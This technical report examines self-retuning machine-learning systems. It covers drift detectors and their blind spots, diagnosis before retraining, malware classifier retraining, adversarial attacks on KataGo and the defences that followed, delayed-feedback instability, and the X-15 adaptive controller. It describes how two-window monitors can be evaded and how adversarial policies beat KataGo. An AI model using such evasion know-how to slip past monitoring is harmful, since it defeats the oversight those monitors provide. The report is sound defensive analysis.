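Naive Bayes is a simple probability model, and a Hoeffding tree is a decision tree that grows as data arrive. The naive Bayes rows show the usual tradeoff, in which ADWIN is fast and misses the fewest changes but raises about 25 times as many false alarms as DDM. DDM's false alarms are about 170 times more frequent with the tree than with naive Bayes, although DDM itself is unchanged, probably because the tree's error rate varies more as the tree grows. In any system that retunes itself, a threshold that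 suits the current model may therefore be wrong after the retuner replaces that model.

### How detectors compare on real data

Detectors are hard to test on real data because nobody knows exactly when the changes happened. Researchers therefore use artificial streams, real recordings with annotated changes, or real data with changes they inserted.

Iovine and colleagues tested ten detectors on 16 datasets, some artificial and some from INSECTS, a collection of real sensor data. ADWIN caught the largest share of changes and was among the fastest, but was prone to false alarms. DDM and Page-Hinkley had few false alarms but reacted slowly. No detector was best on every measure, and most did worse on gradual changes than on abrupt ones.

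Cerqueira and colleagues compared 14 detectors in the experiment described above. The most consistent were SEED and STEPD, which both compare recent results with older ones. But even these did poorly when the correct labels changed abruptly. SEED had an F1 score of 0.37 and STEPD 0.33, against 0.16 for ADWIN, 0.10 for CUSUM and 0.09 for DDM. Another detector, GMA, caught between 97% and 100% of all changes, but only 5% to 8% of its alarms were correct, so a system that retuned itself after every alarm would nearly always be responding to a false one.

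The scores were low partly because the test was strict. An alarm counted as correct only if it came within a limit of 500 to 2,500 examples, depending on the dataset. The classifier also kept learning, which may have shortened the rise in errors that the detectors relied on. In other ways the test was easier than real use, because correct answers arrived immediately and shuffling the data removed the daily and seasonal patterns that cause many false alarms in practice.

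The comparisons also give different results for the same detector. Cerqueira and colleagues found Page-Hinkley to be one of the worst detectors, even after they tuned its settings on other datasets. Iovine and colleagues, who used default settings, found it competitive overall because it raised so few false alarms. The two teams used different classifiers, data and scoring rules, so it's hard to say which result would hold for a new system.

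Khan and Sadaoui found a similar reversal within one study. They let each detector decide when to retrain a classifier, then measured how well the classifier performed. Among five detectors in the control-chart family, FTDD gave the best results on artificial streams with abrupt changes but the worst on two real streams, of electricity prices and network traffic. A designer therefore has good reason to test several detectors on the system's own past data and to distrust any general ranking, especially one from artificial streams.

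### Detecting change with few labels

The error rate is the best signal that the correct answers have changed, but few organisations can check every decision. Pham and colleagues at Concordia University and the telecommunications company Ericsson built a detector called CDSeer to reduce the number of checks.

CDSeer runs a second model, the "inspector", beside the base system. Both models predict an answer for every input, and a standard detector such as Page-Hinkley tracks how often they disagree. To keep the inspector up to date, CDSeer takes the latest 1,000 inputs, groups similar ones together and has an expert label one example from each group. It is designed to need labels for at most about 1% of the data. CDSeer stores the fifteen most recent labels, applies them to similar unlabelled inputs and retrains the inspector on the result. When the correct answers change, new labels conflict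 with old ones, and the retrained inspector disagrees with the base system more often.

The team tested CDSeer on a month of Ericsson's router data, in which equipment upgrades had twice changed how the measurements related to network congestion.

| Detector | Share of data labelled | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page-Hinkley with every label | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| ECHO, an earlier method that also saves labels | 48.1% | 14.3% | 100% |
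| CDSeer | 0.6% | 71.4% | 100% |

CDSeer also made the work easier to plan. It sent experts 80 requests over the month, compared with 22,459 from ECHO, and the experts could answer several at once or swap an example for an easier one from the same group.

This is a large saving, but the router data contain only two real changes, so a recall of 100% means that CDSeer found both. On two artificial datasets, its recall was 80% and its precision was 48% and 62%. On Google data about failed computing jobs, its recall was 36%. The Google figure is less reliable because the true changes are unknown, so the team compared CDSeer with the alarms of a Page-Hinkley detector that had all the labels. The CDSeer code and the router data are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the main test.

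The team also didn't report detection delay, which a shortage of labels is likely to lengthen. At a labelling rate of 0.6%, about 2,500 inputs pass before fifteen new labels have replaced the old ones, and until then the inspector learns from a mixture of old and new labels. A shortage also makes each wrong label more damaging than it would be if labels were plentiful. If fifteen labels are spread across 1,000 inputs, each one determines the answer for about 67 inputs on average.

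### The blind spots of two-window detectors

More data and more labels reduce noise, but some detectors would miss certain changes even with unlimited data. Hinder and colleagues worked out exactly which changes these are for detectors that compare a window of recent data with a reference window. The reference window can be fixed at the start, grow to include all earlier data, or slide just behind the recent window.

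A detector that compares only the overall mix of data in each window misses changes in the order of the data within it. Suppose spam makes up a steady 20% of mail while the monitor records a fixed reference. Later, spammers send the same amount only at night, so the share is 40% for twelve hours and 0% for the next twelve. If mail volume is constant, every 24-hour window still contains 20% spam. A monitor that compares these windows with the reference finds no difference, even though the filter receives twice the usual share of spam every night.

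The team's theorem makes this general. A change escapes the detector if, in every pair of windows it compares, each kind of data is equally common on average in both. If any pair differs, the detector will find the change, given enough data. The result doesn't depend on how the detector measures the difference between windows, as long as the measure registers every difference between two distributions. The choice of windows alone decides what it misses:

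- With two sliding windows of equal length, it misses any pattern that repeats with exactly that length.
- With a fixed reference, it misses patterns that repeat with the length of the recent window, provided their average matches the reference.
- With a growing reference, it misses changes during the initial reference period if the data afterwards stay constant at that period's average.

These results assume that the detector updates after every data point. If it updates only after each block of data, any change that starts and ends within a block can go undetected.

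To test the theorem, the team built streams of 1,000 samples with changes designed to escape a particular detector. The recent window had 100 samples, and the reference initially had 100 or 150. They ran each setting 500 times and recorded the smallest p-value in each stream. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if nothing had changed, so a detector raises an alarm when the p-value is low. All the streams contained real changes, so the correct value was always 0. The ranges below are for detectors with a fixed reference and leave out the highest tenth and lowest tenth of the runs.

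| Stream designed to escape | Reference of 100 samples | Reference of 150 samples |
|---|---|---|
| A reference of 100 samples | 0.26 to 0.49 | 0.00 |
| A reference of 150 samples | 0.00 | 0.22 to 0.65 |

A typical alarm threshold is 0.05, so each detector raised no alarm on the stream designed to evade it but easily detected the change in the other. Changing the length of the reference moved the blind spot without removing it. The results matched the theory across all streams and window types, with one exception.

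One remedy is to combine detectors, because a change then goes unnoticed only if all of them miss it. The detectors therefore need to miss different changes. Sliding windows of one day and one week, for example, both miss a pattern that repeats daily, because such a pattern also repeats weekly. A growing reference and a pair of sliding windows work much better together. The sliding windows miss only repeating patterns, while the growing reference misses only early changes followed by constant data, and no real change fits both descriptions. However, each added detector brings its own false alarms, unless the designer makes all the detectors stricter.

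Another remedy is to look for any change within a single window instead of comparing the averages of two. Hinder and colleagues state that such detectors don't have these blind spots, but they didn't test one in their experiments. By the same logic, ADWIN should have fewer blind spots than a detector with fixed windows, because it tries many splits of its data. But it still compares only averages of a single number, so it can miss a change that doesn't affect that average.

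Designers can also make use of a blind spot. Hinder's team looked for leaks in a drinking-water network, where pressure follows daily and weekly cycles in water use. The detector flagged weekends when its windows were one day long, but with one-week windows it mainly flagged the leak, because the normal weekly cycle fell into its blind spot. One-week windows would also hide a harmful pattern that repeated every week with a constant average.

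It's unclear how easily an attacker could exploit these gaps. The team warns that the hidden changes may be numerically unstable, so small deviations could expose them. An attacker would need to know the window lengths and control the timing of the data closely, because a pattern that drifted out of step with the windows would produce different averages. The team's streams had perfect timing and no ordinary traffic mixed in, which an attacker targeting a busy mail service would not have.

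## How the retuner changes the system, and which attacks that stops

When the monitor raises an alarm, the retuner selects a change, which can range from adjusting a single number to rebuilding the base system. Broader changes can repair more kinds of fault, but they usually need more data, take longer and are harder to undo.

### Five kinds of change

The smallest change is moving a threshold. A mail provider can choose a new value from a few thousand labelled messages, apply it in seconds and restore the old one just as fast. But moving the threshold only shifts the balance between missed spam and blocked legitimate mail. If a disguise lowers a spam message's score to 0.20, no usable threshold will catch it, because too much legitimate mail scores higher than that.

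Hyperparameters are settings that control how a model learns or behaves, such as the learning rate or the maximum depth of a decision tree. In the grid experiment, the retuner raised one of them, the share of random moves. Some hyperparameters take effect immediately, while others, such as tree depth, take effect only at the next training run. Finding good values can take many trial runs, each scored on labelled data held back from training. Resetting a hyperparameter is easy, but it doesn't erase what the model learned under the other setting.

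The retuner can also switch to a stored model. It needs only enough recent labelled data to tell which stored model does best, and it can switch back at any time because it keeps both models. This works when old conditions return, so a shop's fraud model from last December may suit this December. It doesn't help as much against new tactics, because an old spam filter wasn't trained on the disguises spammers use this year.

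Retraining on recent data is the first of these changes that can teach the model a new pattern. It needs correctly labelled examples from the new conditions, and waiting for the labels often takes longer than the training. The provider can undo the retraining only if it has kept the earlier model. Any corruption in the new data also passes into the retrained model.

The most extensive change replaces the type of model or the features it uses. New features may require data that nobody has collected, and other software may depend on the old features. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) gives the example of a renamed data field that put fourteen downstream models and two dashboards at risk. Undoing such a change can require restoring several connected parts together.

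| Change | Data needed | Typical speed | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a threshold | A small labelled sample | Seconds | Restore one number |
| Change hyperparameters | Labelled data for trial runs | Seconds to hours | Restore the setting; what the model learned remains |
| Switch to a stored model | A recent labelled sample | Seconds | Switch back |
| Retrain | Many recent labelled examples | Minutes to days, plus the wait for labels | Restore the saved model |
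| Replace the model or features | A full training set, perhaps with new measurements | Days to months | Restore the model and everything that depends on it |

### Diagnosing the cause before choosing a change

Many adaptive systems give the same response to every alarm, usually retraining. *Self-Healing Machine Learning* (Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2024) calls such systems "reason-agnostic" and shows how they can go wrong. Suppose a sensor malfunctions and 80% of the labels in one batch of data become random. The monitor correctly detects a change, but a model retrained on that batch will do worse than one left alone. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct failing medical models, compares using the same response every time to treating a patient without a diagnosis.

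Rauba's team adds a diagnosis between the alarm and the change:

1. The monitor estimates how likely it is that the model has degraded.
2. The diagnosis step assigns a probability to each possible cause.
3. The adaptation step uses those probabilities to propose several actions.
4. The testing step tries each action on recent data and picks the one with the lowest expected loss.

In one example, a model that predicts diabetes suddenly gets worse. The system assigns a probability of 95% to bad data, 3% to concept drift and 2% to overfitting (learning accidental details of the training data). It proposes two repairs. One removes impossible values, such as ages above 200, and retrains the model. The other adds combinations of features. The first does better on new data, so the system adopts it.

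The team measures the certainty of a diagnosis by its entropy, H = −Σ ζ(z) log ζ(z), where ζ(z) is the probability of cause z. Entropy is zero when one cause has all the probability. If the system picks a cause at random according to these probabilities and then acts on it, the best diagnosis has zero entropy, because mixing in a worse action can only raise the average loss. The best diagnosis here is the one that leads to the best action, and it may not be the true cause. A system that is certain of the wrong cause also has zero entropy, so the testing step is still needed even when the system is certain.

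One version, called H-LLM, uses a large language model to suggest causes and repairs from a numerical summary of the data before and after the change. The test used simulated diabetes data. At one point, the relation between the patients' features and the disease was changed, and some of the values were corrupted at the same time.

| Response | 5% of values corrupted in 2 columns | 5% in 8 columns | 1% in 3 columns | 20% in 3 columns |
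|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 44% | 45% | 43% | 46% |
| New model trained on recent data | 70% | 50% | 77% | 61% |
| H-LLM | 93% | 68% | 95% | 70% |

The figures are accuracies. H-LLM did better because it removed the records it judged corrupt before retraining. But the comparison doesn't include a simple rule that always removes extreme values first, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the diagnosis and how much from the cleaning. The researchers also corrupted features in five standard datasets. In one set of these tests, H-LLM beat the best alternative by 2 percentage points on airline data and by up to 21 on poker hands and forest types. Here too, the researchers chose a fault the system could repair. H-LLM was better at finding the corrupted variable when the corruption was larger and more widespread, so a subtle fault could still mislead it.

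The testing step may be the most widely useful part of the design. H-LLM applies a repair only if it beats doing nothing on the test data. This reduces I, the loss from responding to a false alarm, in the grid experiment's condition D × V > F × I, so the monitor can be more sensitive. But the test needs a representative sample from the new conditions, which takes time to collect and which an attacker may be able to influence.

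Later systems still diagnose problems but limit how they act on the diagnosis. In *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines*, a repair needs approval under a set policy before it takes effect, and if it fails its checks, an engineer receives the completed investigation. In one example, the system traces drift in a model's inputs to a promotional campaign and finds a record of a similar episode that retraining had fixed. The renamed data field would also have triggered an alarm, but retraining would have been the wrong response to it.

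A diagnosis based on corrupted data can be wrong. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026), which concerns language-model agents, therefore requires the part that repairs the main system to be isolated from whatever misled that system. H-LLM only partly meets this requirement, because its language model works from a summary of the suspect data.

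### Retraining when malware changes

Malware changes constantly, partly because its writers want to avoid detection. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) describes 400 experiments on how often a malware classifier needs retraining. The experiments used 23,190 samples of Android malware from five families, dated between 2005 and 2020. In each experiment, a model had to distinguish one family from another. The researchers sorted one family's samples by date and divided them into batches of 50, each with 30 for training and 20 for testing.

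They compared three strategies, each with four types of model and all 20 ordered pairs of families. The static strategy trained a model once, on the first batch. Periodic retraining trained a new model on every batch. The drift-triggered strategy retrained only after an alarm from one of three detectors, which accounts for 240 of the 400 experiments:

- OCSVM learns the region that contains most samples in a batch, then tracks the ratio of samples outside it to samples inside.
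- MK-Means sorts samples into clusters and tracks how well separated the clusters are.
- MMD is a statistical test for a difference between two batches.

All three detectors monitor only the inputs, so they can raise an alarm without labels, but retraining requires them. The table gives average results for a small neural network, with each detector at a middle point in the trade-off between accuracy and retraining. The last column converts the savings into approximate counts for a family of average length (92 batches).

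| Strategy | Accuracy | Retrainings saved | Retrainings after the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 82.5% | All | 0 |
| Every batch | 96.7% | None | 91 |
| OCSVM alarm | 94.9% | 65% | 32 |
| MK-Means alarm | 94.8% | 58% | 38 |
| MMD alarm | 93.8% | 69% | 28 |

Retraining clearly helped. The weakest type of periodically retrained model averaged 93.3%, while the best static type averaged 84.2%. Retraining after OCSVM alarms kept most of the benefit with about a third of the work.

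The size of the gain is less certain. For each model, the team tried 100 combinations of hyperparameters and kept the one that did best on the test samples. They acknowledge that this gives an upper bound on performance, but argue that the comparison is fair because they tuned all the models in the same way. This method still favours frequent retraining, because a periodic model was tuned to each batch on which it was scored, while the static model had this advantage only in the first batch. The team also chose the detector settings using the final results, which a working system can't do.

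The study also did not test a schedule that retrains on every third batch. That schedule would use about as much compute as the OCSVM strategy, so without it nobody can tell whether the detector triggered retraining at good moments or whether retraining less often was enough.

The task itself is a bigger limitation for security. The models separated malware families from one another, not malware from harmless software. The samples were also historical, so the malware's writers were not responding to these classifiers. The results show that retraining can keep up with recorded change, but an attacker who studies each new version of the classifier is a harder problem.

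### When the loop stops a direct attack

If thousands of disguised messages get past a spam filter, users' reports set off the alarm and the retuner trains the filter on the reported examples. The disguise then stops working for everyone who uses it. This limits how long an attacker can reuse the same method, though it doesn't stop the first messages from getting through.

Retuning can stop an attack only if three conditions hold. First, the attack must damage an outcome that the monitor measures. Users complain about missed spam, for example, but they can't report spyware they don't notice. Second, the attack must last long enough for the system to detect it, collect examples and retrain. Third, the monitor's data must remain intact, because a spammer who can fake user reports may prevent the alarm or make the system retune itself the wrong way.

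The harm before a repair is roughly the harm per day multiplied by the sum of the detection delay and the repair time. In the spam example, two more days to retrain and test the filter would raise the number of extra spam reports from about 3,400 to about 5,600. That is a nuisance the provider can tolerate, and the repair would still prevent much of the harm that would have followed.

Suppose an attacker sends one employee a single message that gives the attacker access to a company's network. One report among 80,000 inbox messages won't trigger an alarm, and one example gives the retuner little to learn from. By the time anyone investigates, the intruder may have stolen data and altered the logs the monitor relies on. Retraining may stop a second attempt, but it can't undo the harm already done. Protection against this kind of attack has to work before the harm occurs, for example by limiting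 what a single message or account can do.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research non-profit FAR.AI, sets a similar limit for advanced AI. It treats even a large temporary loss as tolerable if the loss has no permanent effects and attackers eventually run out of exploits. For a system that relies on repair, the second condition is harder to meet than the first. The board game Go is a good way to test it, because researchers can play thousands of games and each has a clear result.

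### KataGo and the limits of repair by retraining

KataGo is an open-source Go program that far surpasses human players. It learns by playing against itself, and during a game it combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move. More visits usually make KataGo stronger.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could make only legal moves, but during training it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, although human amateurs could easily beat the adversary.

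The team then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. But when the team repeated the training, the new adversary exploited a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This "cyclic" attack won 95.7% of games against the protected version at 4,096 visits, a level at which KataGo is much stronger than any human.

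In December 2022 KataGo's developers began to train it against the cyclic attack by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attack won none of 50 games, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits. Wang's team then trained the adversary further against the repaired network, using about half the computing that the original attack had needed. The adversary then won 47% of games with KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the cyclic attack.

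In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. For the first of these two, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the convolutional design was causing the weakness.

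| Defence | Earlier attack before the defence | Same attack afterwards | New or further-trained attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 99.9%, no search | 0% | 95.7% at 4,096 visits |
| Training on cyclic positions, May 2023 | 97% at 4,096 visits | 0% at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| More of this training, December 2023 | 97% at 4,096 visits | About 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits; 91% at 512 visits with a different trick |
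| Positions from the newer attacks added, May 2024 | 97% at 4,096 visits | About 0% | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 97% at 4,096 visits | Low single digits | 42% at 65,536 visits; 81% at 512 visits with a separately trained attack |
| Vision transformer | 97% at 4,096 visits, against the convolutional network | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The figures are the attackers' win rates. In every row, the defence nearly eliminated the attack it was meant to stop, and then a new attack succeeded. The December 2023 attack, which won 91% of its games, used a new trick. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. Most of the other new attacks were variants of the cyclic one. People find these variants similar and can easily learn to defend against all of them, but training KataGo on one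 variant didn't reliably protect it against the next.

The repairs did make attacks harder. Against the network from the nine-round defence, the separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, the adversary had used less than 5% of the computing that went into the defended network. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a much larger collection of attacks might eventually remove the remaining weakness. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence. A deployed system gets examples from its real attackers without this computing, but it suffers the losses those attacks cause.

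People, rather than an automatic monitor, ran this loop. Researchers and online players found the losing positions, KataGo's developers chose which ones to add to its training, and researchers then tested the result. A monitor that tracked KataGo's confidence would have reacted too late. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring. A monitor that counted lost games could have detected the attack if the adversary kept playing against the same installation.

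The adversaries also trained against frozen copies, so these experiments don't show how well KataGo would do if it kept learning during the attack. Tseng and colleagues proposed such a defence but did not test it. It might prevent the attacker from training against a fixed network, although anyone can download KataGo and prepare an attack in private. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, so their results don't cover later versions.

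Other fields show a similar pattern. *Position* (2025), a paper on provable defences for machine learning, describes a cycle in which each defence answers a specific attack and rarely stops other kinds. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) automated the cycle with AI coding agents, which wrote attacks and defences for a simulated car and humanoid robot over eight generations. New attacks defeated earlier defences, countermeasures restored some of the lost protection, and some failures persisted throughout. In one run, the attacks had begun to target the new defence itself by the fifth and sixth generations. Each robot had only one run, so another might go differently.

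### Adversarial training in a system that keeps learning

KataGo's developers trained it on attacks that people had already found. A designer can also generate attacks during normal operation and train the system on them before a real attacker appears. This is a form of adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs altered to deceive it.

In *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks*, Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) tried this on intrusion detectors for networks of connected devices. Online AutoML automatically chooses models, hyperparameters and features as new data arrive. The team tested five models that learn from one record at a time. During adversarial training, a model learned from each ordinary record, then from an altered copy if the attack program had found a change that deceived the model.

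They gave full before-and-after results for two of the five, both of which combine many decision trees.

| Model | Training | Accuracy on unaltered records | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leveraging Bagging | Ordinary | 99.6% | 83.4% |
| Leveraging Bagging | Adversarial | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| Streaming Random Patches | Ordinary | 99.4% | 91.4% |
| Streaming Random Patches | Adversarial | 99.3% | 98.5% |

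Adversarial training removed most of the damage but slightly lowered ordinary accuracy. The other three models did worse under attack even with this training, and the weakest fell from 98.6% to 93.3%.

The attack was weak, however. It moved one feature at a time by a fifth of its range and kept the change only if that alone produced a wrong answer. It never combined two changes that were harmless separately, so a larger attack budget soon made no difference. The team also froze the models before the attack and tested them on records they had already learned from. The high scores therefore show resistance to a familiar method on data the models had already seen. The KataGo results suggest that a different method could do much better.

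Adversarial training made the accuracy of both models in the table lower and less steady during live learning, when the team scored each unaltered record before the model learned from it. Its effect on drift alarms was mixed. For Leveraging Bagging, alarms from EDDM, a detector that tracks the distance between errors, fell from 10 to 7, while alarms from DDM increased. Nwokoye and colleagues warn against reading fewer alarms as better adaptation. A designer who hardens the base system this way may also have to reset the monitor's thresholds, as after any other model change.

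## How retuning can destabilise the system without an attacker

A system that retunes itself can fail even without an attacker and with every part working as designed. The retuner acts on measurements that its earlier changes have affected. If those measurements come late, or reflect something that retuning can't fix, each change can make the next error larger.

### Correcting an error that has already gone

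Suppose the mail provider adjusts its spam threshold every day instead of waiting for an alarm. The threshold is 0.90, but spam has changed and the best value is now 0.86. Each day the retuner estimates how far the threshold is from the best value and removes half of that error. If labels arrive immediately, the threshold moves to 0.88, then 0.87, and soon settles close to 0.86.

If the labels take three days to arrive, each day's correction is based on the error of three days earlier. In general,

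x(n+1) = x(n) − g × x(n−d)

where x is the error, n the current step, g the fraction the retuner corrects and d the delay in steps. With g = 0.5, the threshold moves as follows:

| Day | No delay | One day's delay | Three days' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.880 |
| 8 | 0.860 | 0.863 | 0.810 |
| 15 | 0.860 | 0.860 | 0.920 |
| 22 | 0.860 | 0.860 | 0.789 |

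In the last column the threshold reaches 0.86 on day 5, but the labels arriving then come from days when it was still too high, so the retuner lowers it for three more days. Once labels arrive from days when the threshold was too low, the retuner raises it too far, and each swing is larger than the last. By day 22 the threshold has left the permitted range of 0.80 to 0.95, although spam has not changed since day 0.

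The error settles only if

0 < g < 2 × sin(π / (2(2d + 1)))

In *Stability of a Delay Difference System*, Kipnis and Komissarova (2006) credit this result to Levin and May, who published it in a population biology journal in 1976. Matsunaga (1999) proves a more general version in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*.

The formula comes from the borderline case, in which the error follows a wave that neither grows nor shrinks. If the wave advances by an angle ω at each step, the change from one step to the next is also a wave, 2 × sin(ω/2) times as high. The correction supplies that change, so g must equal 2 × sin(ω/2). The correction must also arrive at the right point in the wave, which first happens when ω = π/(2d + 1). One full swing then takes 4d + 2 steps, which for a three-day delay is 14 days, the time between the two low points in the table.

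The later its labels arrive, the more slowly a system must retune. The limit on g is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, about 0.45 with three steps and about 0.15 with ten. For long delays, doubling the delay roughly halves the limit. Keeping g below this limit only ensures that the swings eventually die out. To avoid overshooting, g can be at most 0.25 with a delay of one step and about 0.035 with ten.

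The same limit affects gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, which repeatedly moves the model's parameters in the direction that reduces its error. If the error curve is a parabola and the feedback is late, gradient descent follows the equation above, with g equal to the step size times the steepness of the curve. *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates* (2018) proves that gradient descent converges for step sizes up to 1/(20μ(d + 1)), where μ is the greatest steepness. With a delay of ten steps, this is about a thirtieth of the step size at the stability limit. The paper also shows that no method in a large family of gradient methods can avoid a slowdown proportional to the delay.

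When feedback arrives late, a system can correct it as well as slow down its own retuning. *IGT-OMD* (Amoh, Parker and Marrero, 2026) studies models whose forecasts feed into decisions with late outcomes. Its method reduces the step size as more decisions await outcomes, to about 30% of normal when ten are outstanding. It also recalculates old feedback for the model's current parameters instead of applying it unchanged. On a standard control problem, the highest stable learning rate stayed the same at every delay tested, while for methods without this correction it fell by a factor of up to 9.3. In a separate test, the recalculation made no difference at a delay of one round and improved results by 9.5% at a delay of fifty. The recalculation needs a formula for what an old outcome implies about the new parameters, which a mail provider may not have for a user's click.

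### Adaptive control and the dynamics the model leaves out

Adaptive control is the oldest engineering version of a retuner. A controller's gain determines how strongly it reacts to an error. An autopilot with a gain of 2, for example, might move the elevator by two degrees for each degree of error in pitch. The right gain depends on the flight conditions, because the same elevator movement has a much larger effect in dense air at high speed than in thin air. An adaptive controller therefore adjusts its gain in flight.

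In a common design, a formula called the reference model calculates how the aircraft should respond to each command. The difference between this ideal and the actual response is the tracking error, e. The controller then changes each gain, k, according to the rule

rate of change of k = γ × w × e

Here w is the signal that the gain multiplies, and γ sets the speed of adaptation. The designer chooses the signs so that the change should reduce the error.

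By 1980 researchers had proved that several such controllers were stable, assuming that the designer knew certain facts about the structure of the controlled system. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) objected in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that no physical system meets this assumption, because every model omits some fast reactions, such as small vibrations in a structure. Engineers call these omitted reactions unmodelled dynamics.

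The team simulated a system with a slow response and a faster, strongly damped one, but the controller accounted only for the slow response. They varied the command and added disturbances to the measured output (t is time in seconds).

| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t) | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin(8t) | None | No instability seen |
| Constant 2 | 0.5 sin(16.1t) | Unstable |
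| Constant 2 | 0.5 sin(8t) | Output seemed to settle, then became unstable |
| Zero | Constant 3 | Output settled with a steady error for a long time, then became unstable |

Two mechanisms explain the failures. At 16.1 radians per second (about 2.6 cycles per second), the system's response lags half a cycle behind its input. Corrections then push in the same direction as the error, much as the late corrections did in the spam example. The error and the gains grow together until the system becomes unstable.

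The other mechanism works at any frequency. Suppose a disturbance that the controller can't remove appears in both the tracking error and the signal w. The rule multiplies them:

a sin(ωt) × c sin(ωt) = (ac/2) × (1 − cos(2ωt))

This product averages ac/2, not zero, so the gain keeps rising even though the increase never removes the disturbance. Eventually the gain is high enough to set off the fast dynamics. A smaller disturbance only delays the instability. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's size at the output, so halving the disturbance makes that time about four times as long.

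This failure is hard to detect early because the output can look settled while the gain drifts. A monitor that tracks only the output may raise the alarm too late, so it should also track the settings that the retuner changes.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that, unless these problems were solved, existing adaptive algorithms were not a serious practical alternative to other methods of control. Their simulations are strong evidence against the unmodified algorithms, but weaker evidence against adaptive control in general. The rule they tested put no limits on the gains. Constant commands also gave the controller too little information to determine two gains separately, because many pairs produce the same steady output. A more varied command can provide that information, but the system must then tolerate deliberate disturbances.

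### The X-15 and its self-adjusting flight control

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew from dense air to the edge of space. One of the three aircraft had the MH-96, a flight control system that adjusted its own gains. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised each gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, a sign that it was on the verge of instability, and then kept the oscillation below a set size. The system therefore didn't need to measure the air around it or have an accurate model of the aircraft's aerodynamics.

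But other things could hide or imitate the oscillation. Loose play in the control linkages absorbed small movements, so the gain sometimes drifted too high and the aircraft shook briefly once the movement exceeded the play. Pilot commands, turbulence and electrical noise imitated the oscillation and lowered the gain at times when the pilot needed it. On two flights, large commands pushed the electronics to their limits and masked the oscillation. The gain rose past the safe value, and the pilot briefly lost roll control.

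The system was nevertheless reliable over its 65 flights. For flights outside the atmosphere, NASA judged the aircraft better than the two X-15s with conventional control, mainly because it damped unwanted motion earlier during re-entry. Pilots rated the two types about equally in most other phases, so the adaptive system helped most where conditions varied most.

The 65th flight, on 15 November 1967, killed the pilot, Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only fatal flight accident involving an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the accident in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, arcing in the motor of an onboard experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system, and the disturbance lasted nearly three minutes. The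 aircraft gradually turned away from its heading and went into a spin. After three turns, it came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at maximum speed, and within another 17 seconds the aircraft started to break up.

Barshi and colleagues trace the start of the accident to the electrical disturbance, to managers who had not required environmental testing of the experiment, and to the failure of both the aircraft's design and ground control to warn Adams, rather than to the MH-96. They list the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor. But they attribute the destruction of the aircraft to the forces from that oscillation, which they think Adams would probably have prevented by disengaging the system when he switched to manual control. NASA's 1971 account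 differs slightly in emphasising that one axis used up the available control, which left the others without damping until the aircraft's motions exceeded its structural limits.

The original investigation board looked closely at the pilot and the control room. Its recommendations included a heading indicator for ground controllers and medical screening for vertigo, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. The accident did not end the use of such systems. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes an adaptive controller that borrows from the X-15's design, for the Space Launch System, a large rocket.

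### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to make the retuner slower than the base system's own response, so that each change has time to take effect before the next. X-15 engineers did this by slowing the trim motor when the automatic trim system began to oscillate and made the pilot's stick wander. However, a slower retuner takes longer to correct errors. In the spam example with three days' delay, cutting g from 0.5 to 0.1 stops the swings, but the threshold then takes 16 days to come within 0.005 of the best value, compared with three days when labels are immediate. Slower adaptation also only postpones the steady drift that Rohrs and colleagues found.

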